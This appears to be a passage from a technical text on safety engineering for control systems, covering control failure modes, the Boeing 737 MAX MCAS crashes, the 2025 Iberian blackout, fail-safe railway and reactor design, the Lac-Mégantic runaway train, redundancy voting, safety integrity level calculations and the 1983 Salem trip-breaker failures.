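| Primary cause | Share of incidents |
|---|---|
| Inadequate specification | 44% |
| Changes after commissioning | 20% |
| Design and implementation | 15% |
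| Operation and maintenance | 15% |
| Installation and commissioning | 6% |

These figures support looking beyond broken parts, but they come from only 34 incidents, and the 44% is 15 of them. Even if HSE had drawn the 34 at random, the true share could plausibly be anywhere from about 29% to 61%, and incidents investigated and chosen for a booklet are unlikely to be a random sample. Assigning one primary cause to each incident also takes judgement, since design or testing could often have caught a poor specification. The analysis is also old, as HSE's *Out of control* (2003) kept it from the 1995 first edition, although HSE considers the lessons still valid.

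### Failures to look for

Certain failures of control recur in very different machines, and a designer can check for them whichever method they use.

The controller may act on a misleading measurement. O'Reilly's *Chapter 33. Control*, from the accident collection *What Went Wrong?*, describes a firefighting water supply with a low-pressure alarm. Someone shut off the supply by mistake, but water trapped in the pipe kept the pressure up, and the alarm stayed silent. The instrument measured pressure correctly, but the pressure didn't show whether water was available, which is what the designers had wanted to know.

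The controller's model of the plant may also be wrong. With 500 litres in the tank, the heater warms the water by about 1.4 °C a minute. With 50 litres, just enough to cover the heater, the water warms ten times as fast, so it goes from 60 °C to 90 °C in 2 minutes instead of 21. A program tuned for a full tank would switch the heater at the wrong moments, even though the thermometer and relay worked.

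A correct action may come too late. A worker who reaches the tank within five minutes of an alarm is soon enough if the tank is full, but too late if it is nearly empty. The Gripen's warning light also came on too late.

An actuator may be saturated, as the control surfaces were in both Gripen crashes. The tank's program can stop the heating, but it can cool the water only by letting in cold water, and it cannot cool it any faster once the inlet valve is fully open.

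Two controllers may conflict even when each works correctly. Thomas (2018) uses the battery fires on the Boeing 787 as an example. One computer was supposed to run fans and valves that vent smoke from the battery bay. Another unit shut down electrical equipment, including the ventilation, when the battery voltage was low. A burning battery could trigger both the venting and the shutdown.

Finally, a protective action may worsen the fault. The program responds to a low level in the tank by letting in cold water, which would flash into steam if the heater had run dry and was glowing.

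### The Boeing 737 MAX

Boeing gave the 737 MAX larger engines than earlier 737s and placed them further forward, which made the nose more prone to rise at a high angle of attack (the angle between the wing and the oncoming air). To compensate, Boeing added software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), which tilted the horizontal tail to push the nose down when the measured angle was too high. The aircraft had two angle sensors, but MCAS used only one on each flight.

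On 29 October 2018, the angle sensor that MCAS was using on Lion Air flight 610 read about 21 degrees too high, and MCAS pushed the nose down. The pilots raised it with the electric trim switches on their control columns. This interrupted MCAS, but it started again five seconds after they released the switches because the reading was still high. The pilots countered it more than twenty times before the aircraft crashed into the Java Sea, killing all 189 people on board. On 10 March 2019, a faulty angle reading set off the same sequence on Ethiopian Airlines flight 302, and 157 people died.

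The false measurement began both sequences, but it became deadly because the model in the MCAS software treated the reading as the aircraft's true angle and each activation as a new event. One activation could tilt the tail by up to 2.5 degrees, a figure Boeing had raised from 0.6 during development. Two activations without a correction in between could therefore take the tail close to its mechanical limit. In STPA terms, the software gave a nose-down command when the aircraft was not near a stall, and kept repeating it for too long.

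Boeing rated the effect of MCAS activating by mistake in normal flight as "major", two classes below "catastrophic", partly because it assumed that pilots would recognise the movement of the tail and stop it. The US National Transportation Safety Board reported in September 2019 that Boeing had tested this assumption by moving the tail in a simulator, without simulating the faulty sensor that could cause the movement. In the accidents, the sensor's bad reading also made the control column shake and the airspeed and altitude displays disagree, so the pilots had to interpret several problems at once.

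The assumption had some basis. A day before the Lion Air crash, another crew had the same fault in the same aircraft and, with help from an off-duty pilot in the cockpit, switched off the electric power to the tail and landed safely. The Ethiopian crew also switched off the power, but the aircraft was flying so fast that the force of the air on the tail made it extremely hard to move with the hand wheel. The crew apparently restored the power, and MCAS pushed the nose down again. Like a saturated actuator, the manual backup could not supply enough force at that speed.

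The Indonesian report on the Lion Air crash listed nine contributing factors, including the design of the software and a badly calibrated replacement sensor. Boeing's redesign compares the two sensors and disables MCAS if they disagree, allows only one activation for each high-angle event, and limits how far MCAS can move the stabilizer so that the pilots can always overcome it by pulling on the column.

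### The Iberian blackout

At 12:33 on 28 April 2025, the electricity grids of mainland Spain and Portugal collapsed, leaving more than 50 million people without power. A panel of 49 experts appointed by ENTSO-E, the association of European grid operators, published its final report on 20 March 2026 and found no single cause. The accompanying briefing, ENTSO-E's *Expert Panel Final Report* (2026), calls the blackout the first of its kind in Europe because it began with high voltage. Overvoltage also caused a blackout in North Macedonia, according to another ENTSO-E report covered by Balkan Green Energy News.

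The mechanism depends on reactive power, which is energy that passes back and forth between parts of an alternating-current grid in every cycle without doing useful work. In *Iberian blackout*, Bialek explains that, by convention, capacitors produce reactive power and coils absorb it. A surplus raises the voltage. A long transmission line carrying little current produces more reactive power than it absorbs, so voltage tends to rise on a lightly loaded grid.

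Conventional power stations can absorb more reactive power when the voltage rises. Spanish rules had most wind and solar plants absorb it in a fixed proportion to the power they generated, whatever the voltage was. If such a plant cut its output, it absorbed less, and if it disconnected, it absorbed none. This created a positive feedback loop, because high voltage disconnected generators and each disconnection raised the voltage further. Power Magazine's *Anatomy of a Blackout* and the ENTSO-E briefing give the sequence:

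| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 12:03 to 12:22 | Power and voltage oscillate in two episodes; operators damp them by reconnecting lines and cutting exports, which raises the voltage |
| 12:32:00 | Voltage begins to rise quickly; large renewable plants reduce output by about 500 MW |
| 12:32:57 | A transformer near Granada trips and disconnects 355 MW |
| 12:33:16 | 727 MW disconnects near Badajoz |
| 12:33:17 to 12:33:18 | Another 928 MW disconnects in several provinces |
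| 12:33:19 | Spain and Portugal begin to lose step with the rest of Europe |
| 12:33:21 | The alternating-current lines to France disconnect |
| 12:33:24 | The last link, a direct-current line to France, disconnects |

The first large trip shows why an instrument's location matters. The main grid near Granada was at 417.9 kilovolts (kV), within its normal range, according to Modern Power Systems' *Six months after the Iberian blackout*. But the protection acted on the voltage on the other side of the transformer, in the 220 kV network that collected power from wind and solar plants. A similar event had occurred that morning. REE, the Spanish grid operator, reported that between 11:04 and 11:09 the voltage rose by about 30 kV at some substations and railway transformers disconnected at two of them, although the main grid was within limits. REE inferred that the transformers' owner had not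 adjusted them quickly enough.

Spain's voltage limits also left little room for error. Its 400 kV grid could run at up to 435 kV at times, compared with 420 kV in Portugal. Spanish generators had to stay connected only up to 435 or 440 kV, depending on their age, so the margin was at most 5 kV. Some plants had protection set to trip below the required voltage, and some disconnected at once, without a delay to let a brief peak pass.

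The operators' corrections came too late. Spain relied on shunt reactors, large coils that absorb reactive power and that operators connect by hand. At 12:32 only about 58% of this capacity was connected. Operators had disconnected some reactors minutes earlier, when the oscillations had pulled the voltage down, and they had no time to connect the rest. The measures against the oscillations and those against high voltage thus conflicted, as two controllers can, and the operators had to manage both by hand on a very busy morning. EPRI's *Review of the Iberian Peninsula incident investigation* (2026) counts more than a hundred manual switching actions that affected voltage. Two of the power companies in the dispute, Iberdrola and Endesa, paid for that review, but its count draws on the panel's list of actions.

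The last defence was automatic load shedding, which disconnects consumers when a shortage of generation makes the grid's frequency fall. It worked as designed but did not stop the collapse. Bialek argues that it made matters worse, because the disconnected consumers had been absorbing reactive power and the lines were more lightly loaded without them. The voltage rose again and more generators disconnected. The scheme's designers had planned for a shortage of generation, but not for one caused by high voltage.

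Even the official scale for grid incidents was designed for slower events. According to a section of the final report reproduced in *INFORME FINAL SOBRE EL APAGÓN DEL 28-04-2025 EN ESPAÑA Y PORTUGAL (ENTSO-E)* (2026), the voltage in Spain was more than 10% too high for 16 seconds. A voltage violation counts on the scale only after 30 seconds, so the overvoltage that brought down two national grids was not counted.

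The panel used simulations to test what might have prevented the collapse. A larger reserve of equipment able to absorb reactive power could have stopped it. More inertia from heavy rotating machines would not have kept Spain and Portugal in step with the rest of Europe. The panel recommended that generators respond to voltage directly, that shunt reactors switch automatically, and that Spain keep to the European limit of 420 kV. It also wanted grid operators to check the protection settings of power plants.

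### The dispute over responsibility

ENTSO-E states that its report does not assign liability. The Spanish government had already done so in 2025, concluding that REE's failure to manage the voltage was the primary cause of the blackout, according to IET's *Poor planning by grid operator REE blamed for April blackout*. REE blames power stations that did not absorb the reactive power they were supposed to. The power companies reply that REE had received earlier warnings about the voltage, as Nació Digital's *La CNMC obre nous expedients sancionadors a 35 empreses per l'apagada* reports.

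The panel's findings partly support each side. Several large conventional generators met their reactive power target less than 75% of the time, which fits REE's complaint. But the reactors that operators could not connect in time were part of REE's own control system. The rules also set no penalty for generators that missed the target and did not require renewable plants to control voltage. UKERC's *Reflections From the Iberian Blackout* (2026) says that REE had identified the second gap and was waiting for regulators to approve a change.

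That puts the Spanish regulator, the CNMC, in an awkward position, because it is also investigating the companies. *Spain's competition regulator adds renewables sector to sanctioning proceedings for 2025 blackout* (Cándido) reports that REE's president has accused the CNMC of a conflict of interest. The CNMC denies that it shelved the new rule and says the existing means of controlling voltage were sufficient. *Spain's competition watchdog opens nearly 100 sanctioning proceedings over 2025 blackout* (González, 2026) reports that when the CNMC opened its first cases in April 2026, it said the alleged breaches did not in themselves mean that the companies caused the blackout.

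The courts may have to decide part of the question. In October 2026 the oil company Repsol sued the distribution companies of Iberdrola, Endesa and Naturgy for about €120 million and asked the courts to hold REE jointly liable, according to UA.News' *Repsol files €120m lawsuits over Spain blackout*. Repsol was among the companies in the regulator's first group of cases. El Español's *La CNMC ya tiene cuantificadas las primeras sanciones por el apagón* (2026) reports that by December the CNMC had calculated its first fines, all for minor breaches.

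Some of the evidence has been lost or was never recorded. WattClarity's *Final Report released ‘Grid Incident in Spain and Portugal’* (2026) quotes the panel as admitting that it could not explain why some generators disconnected before the blackout, because their owners said they had no fault recordings. Many clocks were also too poorly synchronised to establish the exact order of events. A designer can avoid this problem cheaply by having every protective device record its measurements and actions, timed by a common clock.

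## Choosing the safe state and the response to lost power or signal

After listing the heated tank's faults, its designers have to decide what state the tank should go to when one occurs. With the heater off, the water slowly cools and nobody gets hurt, so the heater should switch off whenever its controller loses power. The inlet valve could flood the room or let cold water onto a glowing heater if it opened during a power cut, so a spring should close it. A spring should instead open the cooling jacket's valve on a chemical reactor like T2's, because a runaway reaction does far more harm than wasted water.

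The designer must also check that the machine can reach the chosen state from wherever a fault might occur, and can then stay there without help. A car with its engine off is safe in a parking space but not in the fast lane of a motorway.

### Using power to keep the machine running

Railway engineers worked out the usual arrangement in the nineteenth century. In 1870 the American inventor William Robinson installed an automatic signal at Kinzua, Pennsylvania. A train entering a section of track pressed a lever, which closed an electrical circuit and set the signal to danger. A lever at the far end cleared it. The signal worked as promised, but Robinson looked for weaknesses. His account in the American Railway Association's *The Invention of the Track Circuit* (1922) describes three situations in which the signal would wrongly show "all clear". A train could break in two, and its front half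 would clear the signal while the rear half still blocked the line. A train could enter from a siding without touching the first lever. Or a wire could break or the battery run down, and the signal would then never go to danger.

Robinson's new design, patented in 1872, used the current to hold the signal at clear. He insulated a section of track, about a mile long, from the sections on either side. A battery at one end sent a current along one rail, through a relay (a switch worked by an electromagnet) at the other end, and back along the other rail. While the current flowed, the relay kept the signal at clear. When a train entered, its wheels and axles connected the two rails, and the current took this shorter path. The relay released, and a counterweight moved the signal to danger. Any pair of wheels in the section was enough, so the signal stayed at danger if a train broke apart and left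 some of its cars behind. A dead battery or a broken wire also cut off the relay's current and set the signal to danger.

Robinson praises his own invention freely in his 1906 account, but anyone can check his reasoning from the circuit. The design does not remove every dangerous fault. A stray current can keep the relay energised, rust on the rails can insulate the wheels, and the relay's contacts can weld together. Makers of signalling relays use carbon contacts because these cannot weld, and they rely on gravity to open the contacts because a spring might break.

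George Westinghouse made a similar change to the train brake. His 1869 brake sent compressed air from the locomotive along a pipe to the brakes on each car. *Railway Wonders of the World* explains that if the train broke in two, the air escaped and the brake was useless. His 1872 automatic brake gave each car its own air reservoir and control valve, according to the American Society of Mechanical Engineers' *Westinghouse Automatic Air Brake*. The locomotive keeps the pipe under pressure while the train runs. When the pressure drops, each valve lets air from its car's reservoir into the brake cylinder, so both halves of a broken train stop.

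The dead man's handle applies the same principle to the train driver, who has to keep a lever or pedal pressed. If the driver collapses and lets go, a spring returns the handle, which cuts the power and applies the brakes. A collapsed driver's body can still hold the pedal down, so many railways added vigilance devices, which sound an alarm and then brake the train unless the driver responds at intervals.

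In most pressurised-water reactors, powered electromagnets hold the control rods above the core. When the current is cut, the rods fall into the core within a few seconds. In most boiling-water reactors, the rods enter from below and gravity would pull them out, so water stored under pressure pushes them in. Like Westinghouse's reservoirs, this works only as long as the pressure lasts.

### The runaway train at Lac-Mégantic

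On the evening of 5 July 2013, a locomotive engineer working alone parked a train with 72 tank cars of crude oil on a slope at Nantes, Quebec, seven miles uphill from the town of Lac-Mégantic. Holding the train there took about 146,700 pounds of braking force, according to the Transportation Safety Board of Canada's *Railway Investigation Report R13D0054*.

The train had Westinghouse-type automatic brakes. Its locomotives also had independent brakes, which take air directly from the locomotive's main reservoir, as the 1869 brake did. Each locomotive and car had a purely mechanical hand brake. The engineer applied the independent brakes and seven hand brakes, released the automatic brakes, and left one locomotive running to supply air.

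The rules required the hand brakes to hold the train by themselves, and the engineer had to test this with all the air brakes released. He left the independent brakes on during the test, which added 215,500 pounds of force and kept the train from moving. The test therefore could not show that the hand brakes supplied only 48,600 pounds, a third of the force needed.

Shortly before midnight the running locomotive caught fire. Firefighters shut down its engine and switched off its electrical breakers, as the railway's instructions required. With no compressor running, air began to leak from the brake system. About an hour later the force from the independent brakes had fallen to 97,400 pounds, reducing the total braking force to 146,000 pounds, and the train began to roll. It reached 65 mph and derailed in the centre of Lac-Mégantic at about 1:15 am. The fire and explosions killed 47 people.

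| Device | What would make it hold or stop the train | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Automatic brakes | A fairly quick fall in pipe pressure | The pressure fell too slowly to apply them |
| Independent brakes | A continuous supply of air | They leaked off |
| Hand brakes | Enough of them, applied tightly enough | They held, but with a third of the force needed |
| Vigilance device | A loss of its electrical power | It stayed connected to the battery and did nothing |

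The automatic brakes were the ones designed to fail safe, but they did not apply because the pressure in the brake pipe fell by only about 1 pound per square inch (psi) a minute. The valves apply the brakes only when the pressure falls by at least about 3 psi a minute. They are designed not to respond to slower changes because ordinary fluctuations would otherwise brake a moving train. In one of the Board's tests, a car's brakes stayed off while the pressure in its pipe fell by 80 psi over 75 minutes.

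A designer can close this gap by adding a trip that depends on the pressure itself. The Transportation Safety Board of Canada describes electronically controlled brakes that apply when the pressure in the pipe falls below 50 psi. At the rate recorded that night, the pressure would have fallen to 50 psi about 15 minutes before the train moved.

Cutting power to a vigilance device usually brakes the train, so the device should have been another defence. On this locomotive, however, it drew its power directly from the battery, so opening the breakers did not affect it. No rule required the brakes to apply when the breakers were opened, and they failed to do so on five of the eight company locomotives the Board tested.

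The Board concluded that the automatic brakes, if they had applied, would probably have held the train until morning. But they also rely on stored air, and in earlier cases the Board had found that such brakes leaked off after one hour and after seven hours. Only the hand brakes could have held the train indefinitely. Without the automatic brakes, the train would have needed 18 to 26 hand brakes, at least twice the company's minimum of nine. Earlier trains had stood safely at Nantes because crews always left a locomotive running, so their safety was not evidence that the hand brakes were sufficient.

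The Transportation Safety Board of Canada also blamed weak training at the company and poor oversight by the regulator. In 2014 it recommended that Canadian railways add physical defences against runaways, according to its *Lac-Mégantic runaway train and derailment investigation summary*. The siding beside the train already had one such defence, a derail, which throws a runaway car off the rails. It protected the main line from cars on the siding, but nothing protected the town from a train on the main line.

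### When stopping is dangerous

Some machines can't reach a safe state without a working controller. If the X-29's flight computers had stopped in flight, any pitch error would have kept growing, whatever position the control surfaces were fixed in. The aircraft's safe state is on the ground with the engine off, and it needs working flight computers to get there. Such a system has to be fail-operational, meaning that it keeps working after a fault.

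An aircraft's need for working controls can change during a single flight. The Airbus A320 is stable, but only electronics connect the pilot's stick to its main control surfaces. Stein explains that if these connections fail, the aircraft can continue to cruise, and the crew can bring it down with a limited mechanical trim system. Losing all control just before touchdown in an automatic landing could be catastrophic.

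In a power grid, each generator has a safe off state, but the grid as a whole does not. Tripping protects a generator but leaves the others to supply its share of the load. In the Iberian blackout, each trip also raised the voltage for the generators that remained. A grid without power is in equilibrium, but hospitals and water pumps must then run on whatever backup they have, and most large power stations need outside electricity to restart. Grid designers therefore try to disconnect a faulty part quickly and keep the rest running.

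A nuclear reactor needs both fail-safe control rods and cooling that keeps working after shutdown. Dropping the rods stops the chain reaction, but radioactive decay in the fuel still produces about 6% of full power immediately afterwards. In a reactor that makes 3,000 megawatts of heat, that is 180 megawatts.

### Three ways to stop a machine

For industrial machinery, the international standard IEC 60204-1 distinguishes three stop categories. A two-wheeled robot that balances upright, like a broom on a hand, shows why the choice matters:

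| Category | What happens to the power | Effect on the balancing robot |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | The stop cuts power to the actuators at once | The robot falls over |
| 1 | The machine stops under control, and then loses power | The robot lowers itself onto a stand, and its motors switch off |
| 2 | The machine stops under control and keeps its power | The robot stands still but keeps balancing |

A category 0 stop depends on the fewest working parts, but it lets the machine coast. A heavy grinding wheel might turn for two minutes after losing power, whereas its motor could brake it in five seconds under category 1. But a category 1 stop depends on the controller, which may be the part that has failed, so designers often add a separate timer that cuts the power after, say, seven seconds, whatever the controller is doing.

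An emergency stop has to be category 0 or 1, because a machine that keeps its power can start moving again. Category 2 suits ordinary pauses, but if people work close to the machine, a separate monitor should cut the power when it detects unexpected movement.

### Missed trips and false trips

A circuit that stops the machine whenever current is lost will also stop it when a fuse blows. Such false trips cost money, and people who see many of them may disconnect the protection. The Gripen's evaluation pilots similarly suggested removing a warning they found a nuisance. In a fail-operational system, a false trip may itself cause an accident. Designers can reduce false trips by using several channels, each with its own sensor and trip circuit, and stopping the machine only when more than one channel trips.

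Suppose each channel has a chance a = 0.01 of missing a real emergency and a chance b = 0.02 of giving a false trip signal in any month, and a false signal lasts until a technician clears it at the end of the month. If either of two channels can trip the machine (one-out-of-two), the system misses an emergency only when both channels miss it, so the chance is a². But a false signal from either channel stops the machine, so the chance of a false trip in any month is nearly 2b. If both channels have to agree (two-out-of-two), the chance of missing an emergency is nearly 2a, and the chance of a false trip in any month is only b².

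With three channels, any two of which can trip the machine (two-out-of-three), the system misses an emergency only if at least two channels miss it:

3a²(1 − a) + a³ = 3a² − 2a³

The same formula with b gives the false trips. If the channels fail independently, the results are:

| Arrangement | Emergencies missed | Months with a false trip |
|---|---|---|
| One channel | 1 in 100 | 1 in 50 |
| One-out-of-two | 1 in 10,000 | about 1 in 25 |
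| Two-out-of-two | about 1 in 50 | 1 in 2,500 |
| Two-out-of-three | about 1 in 3,400 | about 1 in 840 |

One-out-of-two suits a machine that can stop with little loss but would do great harm if it failed to stop. Two-out-of-two makes sense only where a false trip is worse than a missed one. Two-out-of-three makes both errors less likely than a single channel does, which is why it is common in large chemical plants and reactors. It also lets technicians test one channel while the machine runs. If they leave that channel tripped during the test, either of the others can stop the machine. If they bypass it, both of the others must trip to stop the machine, and the chance of a missed emergency rises to about 1 in 50.

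These figures get worse quickly if the channels are not independent. Suppose that 5% of each channel's misses come from something that disables all three together, such as a wrongly calibrated batch of sensors. This common cause alone makes the system miss 0.05 × 0.01 of emergencies, or 1 in 2,000. Adding the independent misses raises the two-out-of-three system's rate to about 1 in 1,300, and a fourth identical channel would not bring the rate below 1 in 2,000.

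### Keeping control by majority vote

Voting can also keep a controller working after some of its channels fail. Comparing two channels shows that something is wrong but not which channel is right. Two channels are enough for a function that can switch off safely, such as the redesigned MCAS, because the 737 MAX can fly without it.

A controller that must not stop needs a majority. Suppose that f channels fail and, in the worst case, all produce the same wrong output. To outvote them, f + 1 channels have to be working, so the total is

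f + (f + 1) = 2f + 1

Surviving f faults by majority vote takes 2f + 1 channels, so one fault takes three and two take five. Stein notes that engineers often claim to survive two faults with only four. This works if the system identifies and removes the first faulty channel before another fails, because the remaining three can still outvote one, but not if two fail together. The formula also assumes that the voter works and that each channel sends it the same output it sends everywhere else. If the channels have to agree by exchanging messages, and a faulty one can send different values to different neighbours, surviving f faults takes 3f + 1 channels.

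A channel that fails once in 10,000 hours has a 0.0003 chance of failing during a three-hour flight. With three independent channels, the chance of losing the majority is about 3 × 0.0003², or one flight in 3.7 million. The designer can compare that figure with the failure probability the regulator allows.

The channels rarely produce identical numbers, even when all of them work. Their sensors read slightly different values and their computers run at slightly different times, so the voter has to accept differences up to some threshold. Integral action makes this harder because each channel adds up its own sensor's random errors, and the totals drift apart until they exceed any fixed threshold. Designers usually synchronise the computers and give them the same data, so that working channels agree exactly. The links between the computers then have to be very reliable too, which requires more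 redundancy.

Synchronised, identical channels also share software errors. An error affects every channel at the same moment, so their outputs still agree and the voter detects no fault. A shared software error destroyed the first Ariane 5 rocket in June 1996. The rocket had two identical units for measuring its motion, both running software from the slower Ariane 4. Shortly after launch, a number became too large for the space the software gave it. The backup unit shut down, and the active unit did the same less than a tenth of a second later. The rocket swerved and broke up about 40 seconds after launch. The designers had specified that a unit should shut down after such an error, which is sensible when the cause is a random hardware fault and a healthy spare is ready. But both units had the same fault, and the rocket could not fly without them.

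One defence against shared faults is to make the channels different. Stein describes the A320's main channels as two pairs built on different brands of microprocessor, with separate teams writing the software in different programming languages. The voter then needs wider thresholds, because the programs give slightly different answers even when all are correct. Separate teams also make some of the same mistakes. In the 1980s, John Knight and Nancy Leveson had students at two universities write 27 versions of one program and ran each on a million test cases. Several versions failed on the same cases far more often than if their errors had been independent, probably because some parts of the problem were hard for everyone.

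Alternatively, designers can keep identical main channels and add a different kind of backup. The Space Shuttle had four identical computer channels and a fifth with different software. The X-29's analogue backup used very basic control laws, so its designers had far less to check than they would have with a second full flight program.

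## Building an independent shutdown and proving that it works

The X-29's analogue backup had to fly the aircraft. Where stopping is safe, a backup can be much simpler, because it only has to detect that normal control has failed and put the machine in its safe state. Engineers call this automatic shutdown a trip. Its designer has to choose which quantity triggers it and at what limit, check that it acts in time, separate it from the normal controller, make it strong enough, test it, and control who can switch it off.

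### The time budget

Suppose a chemical reactor's cooling fails, and a small rise in temperature then grows by a factor of e (about 2.7) every 10 seconds, so the growth rate p is 0.1 per second. Damage begins at 50 °C above the normal temperature. The shutdown opens a valve that floods the reactor with cold solvent.

The trip variable, the quantity that triggers the shutdown, should be as close as possible to whatever does the damage, which here is the temperature of the mixture. Measuring the flow of cooling water would reveal a failed pump sooner, but not scale on the cooling jacket. A designer can use both measurements and let either one shut down the reactor.

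The limit has to be above ordinary fluctuations and well below the point of damage. If the temperature normally varies by 2 °C, a limit of 5 °C above normal should cause few false trips. The time between the trip level and damage is

t = (1/p) ln(damage level / trip level) = 10 ln(50/5) = 23 seconds

The whole chain from sensor to solvent has to act within this time. With plausible figures for each stage, the budget looks like this:

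| Stage | Time taken | Deviation at the end |
|---|---|---|
| The thermometer responds | 4 s | 7.5 °C |
| The logic confirms the reading and sends a command | 1 s | 8.2 °C |
| The valve opens | 6 s | 15 °C |
| The solvent mixes in and starts to cool | 5 s | 25 °C |

The chain takes 16 seconds and leaves 7 to spare. If a thick steel sleeve slowed the thermometer's response from 4 seconds to 12, the shutdown would come too late. Halving the limit to 2.5 °C would gain only 6.9 seconds and bring the limit close to the normal fluctuations. If the deviation grew twice as fast, the total time available would be 11.5 seconds. The designer therefore has to assume the fastest plausible growth and still leave some margin, because a reaction's heat production rises more and more steeply with temperature, so large deviations can grow faster than the formula predicts.

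The final element, here the valve and its solvent, is the part that physically carries out the shutdown. When the solvent starts to act, the deviation is 25 °C and growing by 2.5 °C per second, so the solvent has to cool the mixture faster than that. A valve sized for the moment of the trip, when 0.5 °C per second would have been enough, would be five times too weak.

The shutdown also needs its own thermometer, logic and valve. If it relied on the valve that normally regulates the cooling water, and that valve stuck nearly closed, the same fault would overheat the reactor and disable the shutdown. Some connections between the shutdown and the normal controls are harder to see, such as a shared power supply or a technician who calibrates both thermometers against the same faulty instrument.

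### Safety integrity levels

How reliable the shutdown has to be depends on how often the machine will need it. If the cooling fails once in ten years and the company accepts one burst vessel in 10,000 years, the shutdown may fail at most once in 1,000 demands. Two international standards, IEC 61508 for safety-related electronic systems in general and IEC 61511 for the process industries, sort such requirements into safety integrity levels (SILs). For a shutdown that the plant needs no more than once a year, the levels are:

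| Level | Average probability of failure on demand | Failures |
|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 0.01 to 0.1 | 1 in 10 to 1 in 100 |
| SIL 2 | 0.001 to 0.01 | 1 in 100 to 1 in 1,000 |
| SIL 3 | 0.0001 to 0.001 | 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 10,000 |
| SIL 4 | 0.00001 to 0.0001 | 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 100,000 |

The example's requirement is on the border between SIL 2 and SIL 3.

A shutdown valve may stay in one position for years. If it sticks, nobody notices until a test or an emergency, and engineers call this a dangerous undetected failure. Let λ be the rate of such failures and T the time between tests. The probability that the valve has failed is zero just after a successful test and rises to about λT just before the next one, so the average is λT/2. With λ = 10⁻⁶ per hour and a test every year (8,760 hours), that is

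0.000001 × 8,760 / 2 ≈ 0.0044

This meets SIL 2 but not the company's target of 0.001. Suppose the designer adds a second channel, and either one can shut down the reactor. If the channels fail independently, the average probability that both have failed is

(λT)²/3 ≈ 0.000026

(The divisor is 3 and not 4 because both channels are most likely to have failed at the same time, near the end of the test interval.) On paper the pair has reached SIL 4. But if 10% of failures disable both channels at once, the result is

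0.1 × λT/2 + (0.9 λT)²/3 ≈ 0.00044 + 0.00002 = 0.00046

The pair still meets the company's target, but it fails about 18 times as often as it would if the failures were independent. Shared failures make up 95% of the total. The 10% is usually an engineer's estimate from a checklist, not a measurement. The pair's probability of failure would be 0.00024 with 5% and 0.00089 with 20%.

These figures also assume that each test finds every fault. A technician who moves the solvent valve slightly each year can show that it isn't stuck, but not that the solvent will flow through the pipe behind it. If the yearly test finds only 70% of failures, and the rest stay hidden until an overhaul every ten years, the probability for a single channel becomes

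0.7 × 0.0044 + 0.3 × 0.044 ≈ 0.016

and the shutdown drops to SIL 1. Time spent on bypass counts too. If technicians switch off the shutdown for one day a year while the reactor runs, they add 1/365, or 0.0027, to the average. A bypass therefore needs a time limit, a visible alarm and the approval of a second person.

Nobody can prove such small failure probabilities by testing alone. To claim with 95% confidence that a shutdown fails less than once in 1,000 demands, an engineer would need about 3,000 tests without a failure, because a shutdown that fails at that rate has a 5% chance of passing them all. Designers instead calculate the probability from the failure records of similar parts. This calculation covers only random hardware failures. The standards address design mistakes by prescribing methods of work, such as independent reviews, and give no probability for them. Every real demand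 on a shutdown is therefore valuable evidence, if someone examines what happened.

### Salem

On 22 February 1983, Unit 1 of the Salem nuclear power station in New Jersey was starting up at about 20% power when it lost part of its electrical supply. The water level in a steam generator fell, and the protection system signaled a trip. Two circuit breakers in series carried the current that held up the control rods, so opening either one would have dropped them. Neither opened, according to the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's analysis, *LER No. 272/83-011 and -012*. An operator tripped the reactor by hand about three seconds later, and the rods fell.

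Nobody noticed that the automatic trip had failed. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC, 1983) explained in a letter to Senator Joseph Biden that the supervisor had ordered the manual trip at about the same moment because of the other problems in the plant. The computer had printed the time of each event, but the staff checked only the order, not the intervals. They restarted the reactor the next day without repairing the breakers. On 25 February, at 12% power, both breakers failed again. This time about 25 seconds passed before the operators tripped the reactor.

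The delay did no harm at low power. The NRC also considered what would happen if a reactor of this type lost all water supply to its steam generators at full power. A manual trip within 30 seconds would have prevented any appreciable heating. Without a trip, the pressure would have passed roughly 3,200 pounds per square inch after about a minute and a half. Valves needed for emergency cooling might deform at that pressure, and a trip by then would have done little to lower the peak. The operators at Salem would have been in time, but only because they acted without waiting for the automatic system.

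Each breaker had two devices that could open it. In the first, a current through a coil held a latch, and the breaker opened when the current stopped, which made the device fail-safe, like Robinson's railway signal. The second, called the shunt trip, was not fail-safe because it needed current to open the breaker. The automatic system used only the first device, whereas the manual switch used both. The latch had jammed in both breakers, but the shunt trip worked on both days.

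In an internal NRC memorandum, *Proposed Scram Breaker Test Frequencies at Salem Unit 1*, Houston (1983) notes that the fail-safe device accounted for more than 70% of the known failures of such breakers. Its more complicated latch and the heat from the constant current may have contributed. Designing for loss of power thus protected the breakers against a dead battery but not against a sticking latch, whereas two devices that work differently cover both.

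The operating company blamed a lack of proper lubrication. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Fission Stories #106* says that workers had put an unapproved lubricant on the breakers after a failure in January, and that the lubricant may have made them stick. In both accounts the cause was maintenance, which can affect both breakers in the same way. There had also been warnings, as *Closeout of IE Bulletin 83-01* mentions earlier reports of one breaker in a pair failing.

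Houston's memorandum shows how much the required test interval depends on assuming that the two breakers fail independently. The NRC wanted the breakers to fail on no more than 3 in 100,000 demands. Houston first treated the pair as a single system that had failed once in 250 years of reactor operation. By the formula λT/2, the pair would need testing every 6 days. He then treated the breakers as independent, with 21 individual failures in 220 reactor-years, and the formula (λT)²/3 gave a maximum interval of 35 days.

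Salem had been testing every 62 days. For that interval, the same two formulas give a failure probability of about 0.00034 for the single system and 0.00009 for independent breakers, so the plant missed the target even on the more favourable assumption. The company proposed to test the fail-safe device every 31 days and the shunt trip every 7. Houston supported the first interval but suggested 30 days for the shunt trip. During a test, a single fault in the protection logic could prevent an automatic trip, and technicians might not restore the system properly afterwards. Testing too often can therefore make a shutdown less reliable. But a 30-day interval meets the target only if the breakers are independent, and events at Salem had just shown that they were not. Houston called the calculations preliminary and relied partly on engineering judgement.

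An earlier safety study had estimated that a reactor of this kind would fail to trip on 36 of every million demands. With ten demands a year, that is one failure in about 2,800 reactor-years. If the estimate was right, the chance of at least one failure in the 250 reactor-years that Houston counted was about 9%, so Salem alone does not refute it. The second failure adds little evidence against the estimate, because the company had left the first fault in place. But the NRC also knew of partial failures and other precursors at a rate of about 100 per million demands, which suggests that the estimate was too low.

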